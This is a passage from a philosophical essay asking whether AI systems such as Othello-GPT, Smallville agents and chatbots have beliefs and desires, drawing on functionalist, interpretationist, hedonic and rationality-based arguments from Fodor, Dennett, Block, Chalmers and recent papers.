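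Fodor's causal condition addresses this worry because it requires the state to affect what the system does. The researchers identified the activations that the probe relied on and altered them. Suppose, for simplicity, that one number is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. Changing the 1 to −1 should make the network predict the moves that would be legal if the disc were white. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the predictions did change in this way, even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, so the network cannot have copied those answers from its training games. This is better evidence than the probes alone because it shows that the network uses the information.

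Fodor also wanted the effects to resemble ordinary reasoning, which requires the network to apply what it has learned to new cases. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. In one test, the researchers left games that began with one of these moves out of the training data, and the network did as well on those games as on the others.

Structural accounts require the relations between internal states to mirror the relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Patel and Pavlick, who showed the language model GPT-3 grids of 0s with a single 1, along with examples that said where the 1 was. After examples that used only northerly and easterly directions, the model could also label southerly and westerly ones. Similarly, after seeing which numerical codes went with various reds, it could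 match codes to blues. Both results suggest that the model had information about how the directions or colours are related, and needed only a few examples to connect it to the grid or the codes.

For Othello-GPT, the relevant relations would be which squares are next to each other and which lie in one line. Reading out the 64 squares one at a time does not show that the network's states mirror these relations, although it is hard to see how the network could predict legal moves on an altered board without using information about lines. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees preserves all the relations between its squares, so structure alone cannot determine whether a state stands for one corner or the opposite one. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone is not enough and suggest combining it with other conditions. In this case, the state for a corner is also the one that changes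 when that corner's name appears in the list of moves.

On a teleosemantic account, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and a selection process gives it that function. For the frog's neural state, that process was natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects in a similar way, since it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. They see no reason why it should matter that genetic mutations are random while training adjusts the weights toward fewer errors. On this account, Othello-GPT's board state has the function of tracking the board because doing so helped the network predict moves. If the state shows a black disc on a square that holds a white one, it misrepresents the board.

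The frog's problem arises here too. Training rewarded the network only for good predictions, so someone could say that the state has the function of tracking which moves may come next, and that only the researchers think of it as a board. The structure of the state favours the board interpretation, because researchers read the state square by square and the network must still derive the moves from the squares. A supporter of phenomenal intentionality theory would reply that this makes the interpretation more natural without making it correct.

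Later work also makes the network look less like a player who pictures the board. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that it works out moves from the board partly by using thousands of narrow rules, where a person would apply one general rule about trapped lines. Vafa and colleagues, who studied navigation and logic puzzles as well as games, found that a model can do well on the usual tests even when its internal picture of the domain is not very coherent. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that these narrow rules make the behaviour "less psychological". They also point out that the rules of Othello are much like a grammar, so learning them is not the same as having a model of how physical things behave.

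Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, object to this way of looking for thoughts. Researchers may find a part of an image classifier that responds most strongly to a certain pattern of pixels, and call it a dog-snout detector. But the researchers themselves decided that the pattern was a picture of a snout. If a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever someone thought of Aristotle, nobody would conclude that she was thinking of Argentina. The objection has less force against the Othello experiment, because the researchers used their label to predict how altering the state would change the moves, and the predictions were correct. Cappelen and Dever are still right that the experiment shows the state has content only with the help of a theory of what content is.

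Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. Beliefs have to guide action, and Othello-GPT hardly acts. It gives probabilities to legal moves, good and bad alike, and nothing in it works towards winning. The old chess program better meets the requirement that beliefs guide action, since it chooses its moves by how well they score.

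### Language agents and the Valentine's party

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini look for the missing connection to action in language agents. Their main examples are the agents that live in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A program records each agent's observations in a memory file as English sentences. It then prompts a language model to rate how important each memory is, draw general conclusions from the important ones, and write a plan for the next day. The plan determines what the agent does, and the model can revise it when something unexpected happens.

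One agent's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited all the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions in its plans. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, most philosophical theories of belief and desire imply that such an agent has both. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The agent's conduct fits this description. Interpretationists require only that the goal of a party makes sense of conversations that would otherwise seem unrelated. The agent seems to meet Fodor's conditions too. The sentences in its memory can be true or false, they cause what it does, and one can predict its behaviour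 by reading them as its beliefs and goals.

A few theories may not count an agent with no experience as a full believer. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have a set of dispositions, including some to have conscious experiences. On his view, such an agent could be at most a borderline believer. Psychofunctionalism might also exclude it.

The argument is strongest on causal role, because the programmers designed the memory file to do what beliefs and plans do in everyday psychology. It is weaker on content. A sentence in the memory file is about a party because English speakers use the word "party" for parties, and Searle would call this a plain case of derived intentionality. Functionalists need one of the accounts of representation to show that the agent's states would be about parties however people used the words. Agreement among theories adds little support, since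 most of them already define belief by behaviour or causal role.

Goldstein is more hesitant in his paper with Levinstein. They observe that coding agents now break a task into parts, write and test programs, and change course when a plan fails, which looks very much like acting on beliefs and desires. But a user sets the goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. They think the greatest difficulty is that a small change in the wording of a request can produce quite different behaviour, so no single set of goals explains it all. They suggest that each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own aims. Each agent would then have beliefs and desires, but only for as long as the conversation lasted. The lack of memory is less of a difficulty for agents like those in Smallville, which keep a record from day to day.

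### Cappelen and Dever's argument from conversation

Cappelen and Dever defend the bolder conclusion that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, plans and knowledge. They call this the Whole Hog Thesis. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They add that whoever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that whoever knows something believes it. They also hold that answering is an action, that actions come from intentions, and that intentions involve goals.

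They deny being functionalists. They regard answering well as evidence of a mind, not as the same thing as having one, so the Chinese room does not trouble them. Someone who finds Jones standing over a body with a knife has good evidence that Jones is the murderer, and the mere possibility of an innocent Jones in the same position does not weaken it. A sceptic who wants to defeat the evidence must name something that people have and language models lack, and show that thought requires it.

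Cappelen and Dever say that people are remarkably reliable at telling things with minds from things without them, and estimate that they are right well over 99% of the time. But people acquired that record among humans, animals and furniture, where almost everything that could hold a conversation was human. Developers trained language models on human conversation, so the models would produce fluent answers whether or not they had minds. The record is therefore little evidence of how reliably people can judge whether language models have minds.

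Their argument is also only partly about thought without feeling, because they set consciousness aside as too hard. Someone who accepts the argument could conclude that ChatGPT thinks and feels, or that it thinks without feeling.

### Two ways of explaining the appearance away

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two common strategies for arguing that language models only seem to have minds. The robustness strategy relies on the models' mistakes. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, she has probably memorised answers without understanding arithmetic. Critics draw the same conclusion about a model that solves a puzzle but fails a slightly altered version.

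Grzankowski and colleagues agree that such failures can be good evidence, but there may be other explanations. Models have struggled to count the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of his injured boy, "He is my son." Models have learned the answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and have given it even when the riddle is changed so that the mother died. Similarly, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two although they know it was Noah, and nobody infers that they cannot reason.

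Anyone using the robustness strategy must also decide which features of a human state are essential to it. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when they encounter evidence against their beliefs. Performance tests cannot settle whether this discomfort is part of belief or only accompanies it in humans. If it is part of belief, a machine without feelings has no beliefs, however reliable it is. Otherwise, the absence of discomfort does not show that the machine lacks beliefs.

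These replies could be abused, since a determined defender can find an excuse for any failure. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a bad enough pattern of errors would count strongly against a model. They object to concluding from isolated failures that a model lacks the ability.

The etiological strategy appeals to how a model was made or how it works. Some critics say that talk of beliefs is superfluous because matrix multiplication, or training to predict the next token, already explains the output. Grzankowski and colleagues reply, much as Rapaport does about neurons, that such an explanation need not compete with one that appeals to beliefs. Where the two compete, the critics' explanation must be the better one to make talk of beliefs superfluous. But next-token prediction fits any output, so it cannot be used to predict what a model will be able to do. The claim that a model can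 keep track of what other people believe is easier to refute, because it implies that the model will pass new tests of that ability.

They make an exception for reports of experience. A model's training text contains many descriptions of people's feelings, which plausibly explains why the model produces similar descriptions, without assuming that it feels anything. This kind of explanation is therefore a stronger argument against feeling in language models than against belief.

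Other critics say that models cannot understand anything because of how they were trained. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text cannot be based on any representation of its reader's mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that predicting human text, and later training on human ratings, may well teach a model to represent what people think and want. To rule this out, a critic would have to show that no such representation has formed, which is hard to do.

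They find neither strategy decisive and propose "modest inflationism", the view that people's readiness to ascribe mental states to language models is some evidence for ascribing them. Other evidence can defeat it. This readiness counts for more with undemanding states, which belief and desire may be, and for less with consciousness, which seems to require much more. A model that meets Fodor's conditions would have what they call an "F-belief", a kind of belief that may lack much of what human belief involves.

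They raise the objection that this is trivial. If "F-belief" simply means a state that meets Fodor's conditions, then saying that a model with such states has F-beliefs adds nothing new. They reply that Fodor's conditions pick out a real mental kind, which people and some machines may share, rather than being an arbitrary list, even if the conditions leave out much of human belief.

The answer to the triviality objection partly succeeds. Whether a given model has F-beliefs is a substantive question, since its states might not guide what it does as beliefs do. But someone like Searle would accept that F-beliefs are a real kind of state and deny that they are mental, just as he accepts that hormones turn a plant towards the light and denies that the plant wants anything. Grzankowski and colleagues assert that F-beliefs are mental, but their answer gives him little reason to agree.

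### Whether wanting requires feeling

Desire may be harder to separate from feeling than belief is. On the hedonic theory of desire, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini trace to John Stuart Mill and to Strawson, to desire that something be true is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming true. Some versions add displeasure at its seeming false. A machine that cannot feel pleasure or displeasure would then have no desires, and neither would a conscious being that lacked these feelings.

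An example from Warren Quinn, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention in a note, helps explain the theory's appeal. Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he finds switched off. He would go round the house turning on radios, yet it seems odd to say he wants them on if he sees nothing attractive in their being on. A chess program's tendency to keep its queen may be similar, because it guides the program's moves even though losing the queen does not bother the program.

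Functionalists reply that desires are states that move people to act, and that pleasure often accompanies them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that someone could act purely from duty, wanting to do what is right but taking no pleasure in doing it. Cappelen and Dever say that Josh, presumably Dever himself, wants to run another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure when it seems to him that he has run it. A defender of the hedonic theory can answer that the dutiful person would feel bad about failing, and that Josh would be disappointed to miss the race. Both people also have feelings in the rest of their lives, so the examples do not show that a being with no feelings at all could have desires.

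Functionalists have a better answer to Quinn's case: the man's disposition to turn on radios does only a small part of what a desire does. Desires also direct attention, give people reasons to look for means, and compete with other desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a creature is genuinely attracted to an action when it arrives at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, rather than through compulsion or habit. The party planner in Smallville would meet this condition, because its goal affects which events it attends to and leads it to make and revise plans. But this explains only how one desire derives from another, as the wish to invite the neighbours derives from the wish to hold a party. It does not explain what makes the basic goal something the agent wants, and a defender of the hedonic theory will say that the agent is a more elaborate version of the man with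 the radios.

Cappelen and Dever offer two further replies. The first treats pleasure as a state that moves a creature to act, whether or not that state feels like anything, though a hedonic theorist would say that this is not what they mean by pleasure. The second is that if desire requires felt pleasure, and there is good evidence that language models have desires, then they probably have felt pleasure too. The second reply does not help here, because the machine in question is assumed to feel nothing.

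In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) claim that an AI system without sentience could have the capacity for a conception of the good, although they do not think current systems do. This is stronger than claiming that such a system could want things, and a hedonic theorist would reject both claims.

Stalnaker's theory does not allow machines to have beliefs without desires, because it defines each by the other. If nothing counts as satisfying the chess program's desires, nothing counts as acting on its beliefs either. Someone who wants to grant machines belief but not desire needs another state to take the place of desire, one that directs behaviour towards a result without any feeling about it. The program's scoring of positions could play this role. The program might then believe, in a minimal sense, that it was about to lose its queen, and act to avoid losing it, without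 wanting to keep the queen in the sense that requires feeling. Functionalists would say that a state that plays this role is already a desire, if a simple one.

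## The view that thought is a matter of successful interpretation

Interpretationists hold that a chess program has a belief or desire if ascribing one makes the best sense of how it plays, so on their view a machine that feels nothing can have beliefs and desires. Functionalists instead require a state inside the program that plays the role of a belief or desire.

### Dennett's three stances

In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. For a chess computer, that would mean following the current through every transistor. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing works as its makers intended. A programmer who has read the code can predict that the computer will search to a certain depth and play the line with the best score,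 and she needs to think about transistors only if one fails. Most people who play against the computer can do neither. They take the intentional stance, treating it as a player who sees threats and wants to win.

Suppose that a bishop has just attacked the computer's queen. A prediction from the intentional stance goes like this:

1. The opponent decides to treat the computer as a rational agent.
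2. She works out what it ought to believe. It has access to the whole board, so it ought to believe that the bishop attacks its queen.
3. She works out what it ought to want. It ought to want to win, and therefore to keep its queen.
4. She predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. If only one move saves the queen, she expects that move.

She will often be right even if she knows nothing about the code. But she assumed that the computer was rational in order to work out what it believed, rather than discovering its beliefs first and then finding them rational.

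In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett recalls a programmer complaining that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". An opponent can use this description to plan to chase the queen with knights and bishops. Yet no line of the program's code refers to getting the queen out early. The tendency might come from a scoring rule that rewards control of many squares, combined with a search too shallow to detect the trouble that follows. Fodor would count this as a belief only if the program had an internal state with that content. Dennett thinks the attribution is true if it captures how the program plays.

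Dennett denies that this makes belief a mere convenience for the interpreter. He imagines a Martian who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone, asks her husband whether he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and tells him to buy wine on the way. A human eavesdropper predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, after an enormous calculation, and is baffled that the human did it so easily. Dennett argues that the Martian has missed something real, because the human's prediction would still have held if the husband had taken a different road or a taxi.

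His later paper *Real Patterns* (1991) explains what makes such a pattern real. Data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item. A picture of black bars with some stray dots contains a pattern, because "five bars with a few errors" is shorter than a list of every dot. Descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires similarly compress a great deal of behaviour, with some errors. Two interpreters may find different patterns in the same behaviour and make different errors. Dennett accepts that there may be no fact about which of them is right, as he does for the frog and the fly.

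Donald Davidson reached a related view from the study of language. He imagined an interpreter who starts with only a stranger's behaviour and must work out what she believes and what her words mean. If she points at a knight and says "bishop", she may have mistaken the piece or may use the word differently. The interpreter can make progress only by assuming that most of what she believes is true and consistent, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Davidson was stricter than Dennett about who can have beliefs. He thought a believer must have a language and understand that beliefs can be mistaken, which excludes the chess program. David Lewis's interpreter starts with more than behaviour. As Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, this interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must derive his beliefs, desires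 and meanings from them.

### Interpretation as a definition and as evidence

Goldstein and Lederman (2025), writing about what ChatGPT wants, state a version of interpretationism that applies directly to AI. In this version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. The definition doesn't specify how well is sufficient. The "only if" part is the stronger claim, because it rules out beliefs that contribute nothing to predicting what the system does.

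List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses Dennett's test but rejects it as a definition. He says many people will find it too "interpretivist" to hold that anything we can usefully predict as an agent is by definition an agent. He treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but gravity would exist even if nobody explained anything. List concludes that there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. He adds, as Rapaport does, that this description and a description of their algorithms can both hold.

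*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion, that even sophisticated "intentional-like behaviour" should not be confused with evidence of real intentionality. This is hard to accept without another explanation of the behaviour. But List's realism also raises a problem, because if successful interpretation is only evidence of belief, belief must be something else. List defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. An AI system therefore needs representations to have beliefs or desires, which moves his view a good way towards functionalism.

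### The thermostat

Searle objected that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs implies that there are minds everywhere. Dennett replies that anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything, but that doing so is often useless. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this predicts only that the lectern will not move, which we already knew. Saying that a river "wants to reach the sea" is worse, because it leads to false predictions. A river that runs into a deep basin will form a lake there instead of reaching the sea, as we could predict just from knowing that water runs downhill.

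The thermostat is harder to dismiss because it does keep the room at a certain temperature, but talk of beliefs adds almost nothing to the rule "the heating comes on below 20 degrees", which predicts everything it does. Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat until it can also check the windows for draughts and buy its own fuel where it is cheapest. No simple rule then predicts its behaviour, so the intentional stance starts to be useful. He sees no particular improvement at which belief begins.

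This reply makes having beliefs a matter of degree, with the thermostat at the bottom of the scale. Some people accept this, since being tall or bald is also a matter of degree. A more serious difficulty is that the stance's usefulness depends on who is predicting. A child who cannot follow the rule about 20 degrees may find it very helpful to think that the thermostat wants the room warm, while the Martian can predict even people without attributing beliefs to them. Dennett has to claim that the patterns are there whether or not anyone needs them, but then there is a small pattern in the thermostat as well.

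Chalmers says that a thermostat may have no propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense, such as beliefs, but that it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees Fahrenheit and has the goal of bringing it to 70. He calls these states "generalized propositional attitudes". They also include the map-like states of mice and bees, which represent the world without being structured like sentences. People do not usually think that having a model or a goal requires a mind, so an engineer can ask what a system's goals are without first settling whether it has a mind.

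### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains a more damaging example. Suppose programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly, and store the list in a machine. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends back the next line. It converses as well as a person for an hour, so an interpreter who sees only the conversation will credit it with beliefs about the weather, poetry and chess. Block thinks it is about as intelligent as a toaster, and that any intelligence on display belongs to the programmers.

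Chess endgame tablebases store the result with best play for every position with up to seven pieces, so a program can play these positions perfectly by looking up each move. Another program computed the results beforehand, and the one playing works nothing out during the game. An opponent would still say that it wants to promote its pawn and sees that the king is in the way.

One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If a speaker had only ten sensible lines to choose from at each of a hundred turns, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that converses for an hour must therefore produce its replies in a way that needs far less storage. Language models must do this too, since they have far too few weights to hold every possible conversation. If so, good conversation can still be evidence of thought. But Block's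 example was about what thought is, so it needs only to be conceivable. Anyone who answers it by pointing to the size of the list has conceded that thinking does not consist in behaviour.

An interpretationist can instead accept that Block's machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, points out that Dennett's and Davidson's views already imply something at least as strange. On those views, if a lump of solid balsa wood always acted exactly like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous, it would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous, though such wood is presumably physically impossible. This reply gives up much of the explanatory value of belief. When a person gives a hundred answers that fit the belief that it is raining, we suppose that the answers have a common source. In Block's machine, each answer is a separate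 entry, and deleting one would leave the other ninety-nine unchanged.

Interpretationists can also add a condition about a system's internal workings. Lewis's interpreter, who knows all the physical facts, can see the list and refuse to credit the machine with beliefs. I think interpretationists give up the least with this reply, since it can exclude the list without requiring a separate state for every belief, and so can still credit beliefs to the program that gets its queen out early. But behaviour is then no longer enough, and interpretationists must say which internal arrangements disqualify a system and why.

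Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four criteria for judging from internal evidence of this kind whether a state inside a language model represents a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the state should tend to match the truth, fit with the model's other belief-like states, work in the same way across different subjects, and guide what the model does. No one criterion is enough, since a state might track the truth about cities perfectly and have no effect on any answer. In *Can We Attribute Beliefs and Desires to AIs?*, a public talk in March 2026, Herrmann applied older philosophical work on interpreting other people to systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. He noted that an AI system is an unusual subject because researchers can look inside it, yet often struggle to make sense of what they find.

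### An experiment on belief and action

Interpretation can also succeed too easily. If a chess program throws away its queen, an interpreter can say that it wanted to lose, or that it thought queens were worthless. Wilder observes in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences will rationalise any behaviour. An attribution is useful only if there is a standard for how beliefs and actions ought to fit together.

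*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes such a standard from decision theory and tests nine models against it, using 500 cases in each of three areas. A model might read a patient's profile and consider whether he has chronic kidney disease. It might read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy among them, and consider whether a certain player is the werewolf. Or it might read the materials of a social science experiment and consider which of two conditions produced the higher average.

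The researchers asked the model sixteen separate questions about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges, or in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the standard for saying yes to the model. The other twelve stated a standard as a probability above which to say yes, as a bet, or as how bad one possible mistake was relative to the other. These three versions are equivalent for anyone who simply maximises expected points. A bet that wins *r* points if the patient is ill and loses one point if he is not has an expected value of *pr* − (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of illness. This is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). So someone offered nine points should accept if she thinks the chance of illness is above 10%, and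 she should screen the patient above the same threshold if missing the disease is nine times as bad as a needless test.

Smolin and Wilder then asked whether one number per case could account for all sixteen answers. They call the number *z*, let it range from 0 to 1, and interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For each decision they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0,

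where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). In words, the more strongly the model believes in the event, the more likely it is to say yes. The values of α and β are fixed for each question and only *z* changes from case to case, so the formula cannot bend to fit whatever the model happens to say. The researchers fitted it on some cases. On new cases they estimated *z* from the three reports of likelihood alone and predicted the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse.

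For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the best models, the formula also remained accurate when it was fitted to two of the three ways of stating the standard and tested on the third, or fitted to two subject areas and tested on the remaining one. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions. With the best models, a single stated probability did over 90% as well as all the other answers together. Many weaker models needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently, but the strongest models hardly showed this difference.

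These results are good evidence that the strongest models' choices fit together as a believer's should, at least in one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question. They do not show more than that, and Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all of them and still deny that the models believe anything. A simple calculator that turned a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk score and compared it with the stated threshold would do extremely well, as would a suitable lookup table. The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a model may have written out a fresh estimate each time and compared it with the threshold. That would make its behaviour consistent, but it need not involve a belief that lasts from one question to the next. Since the user supplied the standard in most of the decisions, the experiment also provides little evidence about whether the models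 want anything.

The researchers also tested whether any beliefs would belong to the model as a whole or to each conversation. They had two models reason about a case several times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had started from. Two conversations with the same model can therefore end up with different beliefs, if they have beliefs at all. This fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation may involve a separate agent.

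### Belief with an asterisk, quasi-belief, role play and make-believe

Several philosophers want to keep the useful part of interpretationism without claiming that machines literally believe things. Schwitzgebel, who counts a machine without experience as a borderline believer at best, proposes the word "belief*" for a state defined by the right behavioural dispositions, whether or not the system has experience. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it reliably gives that answer when asked, rarely produces statements that conflict with it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and does not change its answer without new evidence.

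Models have failed this test. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded it was cobalt. He judged that it had no belief* on the matter, though he thought models of the time came close enough to having beliefs* about widely known facts, such as the capital of France. He expects people to drop the asterisk in practice. If someone moves the pills while a nursing robot is out of the room and the robot goes to the old drawer, he predicts that everyone will say it thinks the pills are still there.

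In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the more neutral term "quasi-belief". He argues that we can understand the models we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. An interpretationist would define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He thinks a model can have them despite some inconsistency, provided that there is a consistent core. He also holds that the quasi-agent is tied to a particular conversation thread and its memory, so it is neither the model in the abstract nor the computer that runs it.

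Chalmers is also interested in finding such states inside the machine. He argues that knowing which concepts are active is not enough, since the same concepts are active in "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". It also matters whether a system has an outcome as a goal or merely expects it. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. According to The Decoder, he accepts that a complete log is impossible because a system might have infinitely many attitudes, but thinks partial logs are feasible.

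In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warns that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see the systems as more human than they are. With Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, he later proposed in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we regard a chatbot as playing a character. In their example, a game of twenty questions, a person who says she has thought of an object has usually chosen one, but a model can generate the same sentence without having chosen anything. If the user makes it produce its final answer again, the new answer may be a different object that fits all the earlier replies. On this account, only the character had an object in mind. The example is convincing for an object that has not yet been named in any text, but less so for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France. A model that gives the same capital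 in nearly every role has something that does not belong to any one character.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a game of make-believe. People play such games to learn things as well as for fun. Someone can say that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, and although there is no boot, her listener learns where to find the town on a map. Similarly, a user can pretend that a chatbot is telling her something and so learn a fact about the world, even if its words literally mean nothing. The user does the pretending here, whereas in Shanahan's account the chatbot plays a part, and someone may talk to it without realising this.

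### What would be lost if machines only behaved as if they believed

Someone playing the chess program can expect it to bring its queen out early whether it thinks it should or only plays as if it did. But if it only plays as if it did, she cannot explain the move by what the program thinks. When she says that a friend took an umbrella because he believed it would rain, she implies that he would have left it at home without that belief. List's test for whether a mental state controls an action is that the agent would not have acted without it, and would have acted with it in other similar circumstances too. A belief that exists only in a manner of speaking cannot make that difference, so something else must explain why the predictions succeed, just as gravity explains why predictions about the river succeed.

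The obvious explanation for a language model's behavior is that it imitates text by people who had beliefs. If so, the model should act like a believer where its training offers something to imitate, but may stop when a situation is unfamiliar or a prompt suggests another character. The success of Smolin and Wilder's formula on new subjects counts against a crude version of this explanation, but bets and probability thresholds are familiar to a system trained on so much text.

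Lying would need a new definition too, because to lie is to say what one believes to be false. An evaluator could still compare a model's output to a user with its output or behavior elsewhere, and call a mismatch a quasi-lie. That may be enough to catch unreliable systems. But on Mallory's account, relying on a chatbot is more like relying on an instrument than on a person, who can be blamed for giving their word in bad faith.

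Committed interpretationists will say that these losses are imaginary, because a robust pattern is all that makes human beliefs real too. A commenter on pauldfr's Substack compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist because the best theory of geology needs them, and which nobody calls "as if" plates. Anyone who thinks that people really believe things while machines only seem to must say what else people have. Schwitzgebel answers that we care what a friend believes partly because we care what she feels, including her surprise when she turns out to be wrong. Dennett's test leaves out such feelings, and a machine with no experience has none, however well the test predicts its behaviour.

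## The view that machines lack reasons, norms or meaning, whether or not they feel

Someone who thinks that feeling has nothing to do with thought can still argue that today's machines lack rationality, norms or meaning, and therefore do not think.

### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue as follows:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
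2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid because both premises can be true only if ChatGPT does not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reconstruct the argument in *How LLMs Might Think* to reject it. By their account, Stoljar and Zhang use "rational" in a modest sense. They call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with.

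The first premise takes the old idea that thinkers are rational by nature and applies it to ChatGPT. The idea allows for many mistakes, including the systematic ones that psychologists have found in human judgement. Stoljar and Zhang defend it by imagining a creature that never responds correctly to its evidence, so that none of its beliefs supports another. They think it is better to say that this creature does not think than to say that it thinks extremely badly. Davidson would have agreed, since he held that an interpreter cannot work out what a stranger believes unless most of the stranger's beliefs fit together.

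The second premise depends on what ChatGPT's evidence is. Stoljar and Zhang hold that if it had beliefs to reason from, they would be about patterns of tokens, such as "France" often following "Paris is in". A model that drew a conclusion about the city from this pattern would be confusing a word with the thing it names. If its conclusions were also about words, its inferences might be correct, but it would be thinking only about tokens.

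This argument seems too quick. People write "Paris is in France" mostly because Paris is in France, so the fact that the sentence is common is evidence that it is true. A historian reasons similarly when she relies on letters about a battle she never saw. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that she knows what the words in the letters mean, while the model has only the words. But their premise would then be a claim about what the model's states are about. The Othello experiment counts against the assumption that training on strings of symbols can produce only states about strings of symbols.

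The original argument was about ChatGPT as it was in 2024 or earlier, when few chatbots wrote out a long chain of thought before answering. As a claim about behaviour, the second premise is much harder to defend for the systems of 2026. The strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested made decisions that fitted their own estimates of probability, and coding agents rewrite a program when it fails a test. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) defends the more cautious view that models have a "stochastic core" and only appear to perform abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that best explains it. Good answers alone cannot refute this view, because it concerns how the models arrive at them. Good answers also do not refute Stoljar and Zhang's claim about tokens, now the main support for the second premise, because that claim would apply equally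 to a model that never made a mistake.

### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise, arguing that a bad inference is still an inference. A maths teacher who marks a student's inference wrong still accepts that the student made one. Since making inferences is a way of thinking, a system that is irrational in Stoljar and Zhang's sense does think.

This shows that any one inference may be bad, but not that all of a thinker's inferences could be. A chess player may make an illegal move by mistake, but someone who makes only illegal moves is not playing chess. A theory of inference by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum gives Gottlieb and colleagues a partial answer. On this theory, a mind makes an inference when a built-in rule takes it from one sentence-like state to another because of their form, and the rule can be a bad one. For example, a rule might take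 a mind from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is wet" to "it rained". A mind whose rules were all like this would still make inferences, though always bad ones. Davidson could reply that an interpreter would then have no grounds for saying that its states were about rain. So whether the first premise is true depends partly on whether inference is a matter of internal processes, as functionalists tend to think, or of what makes sense to an interpreter.

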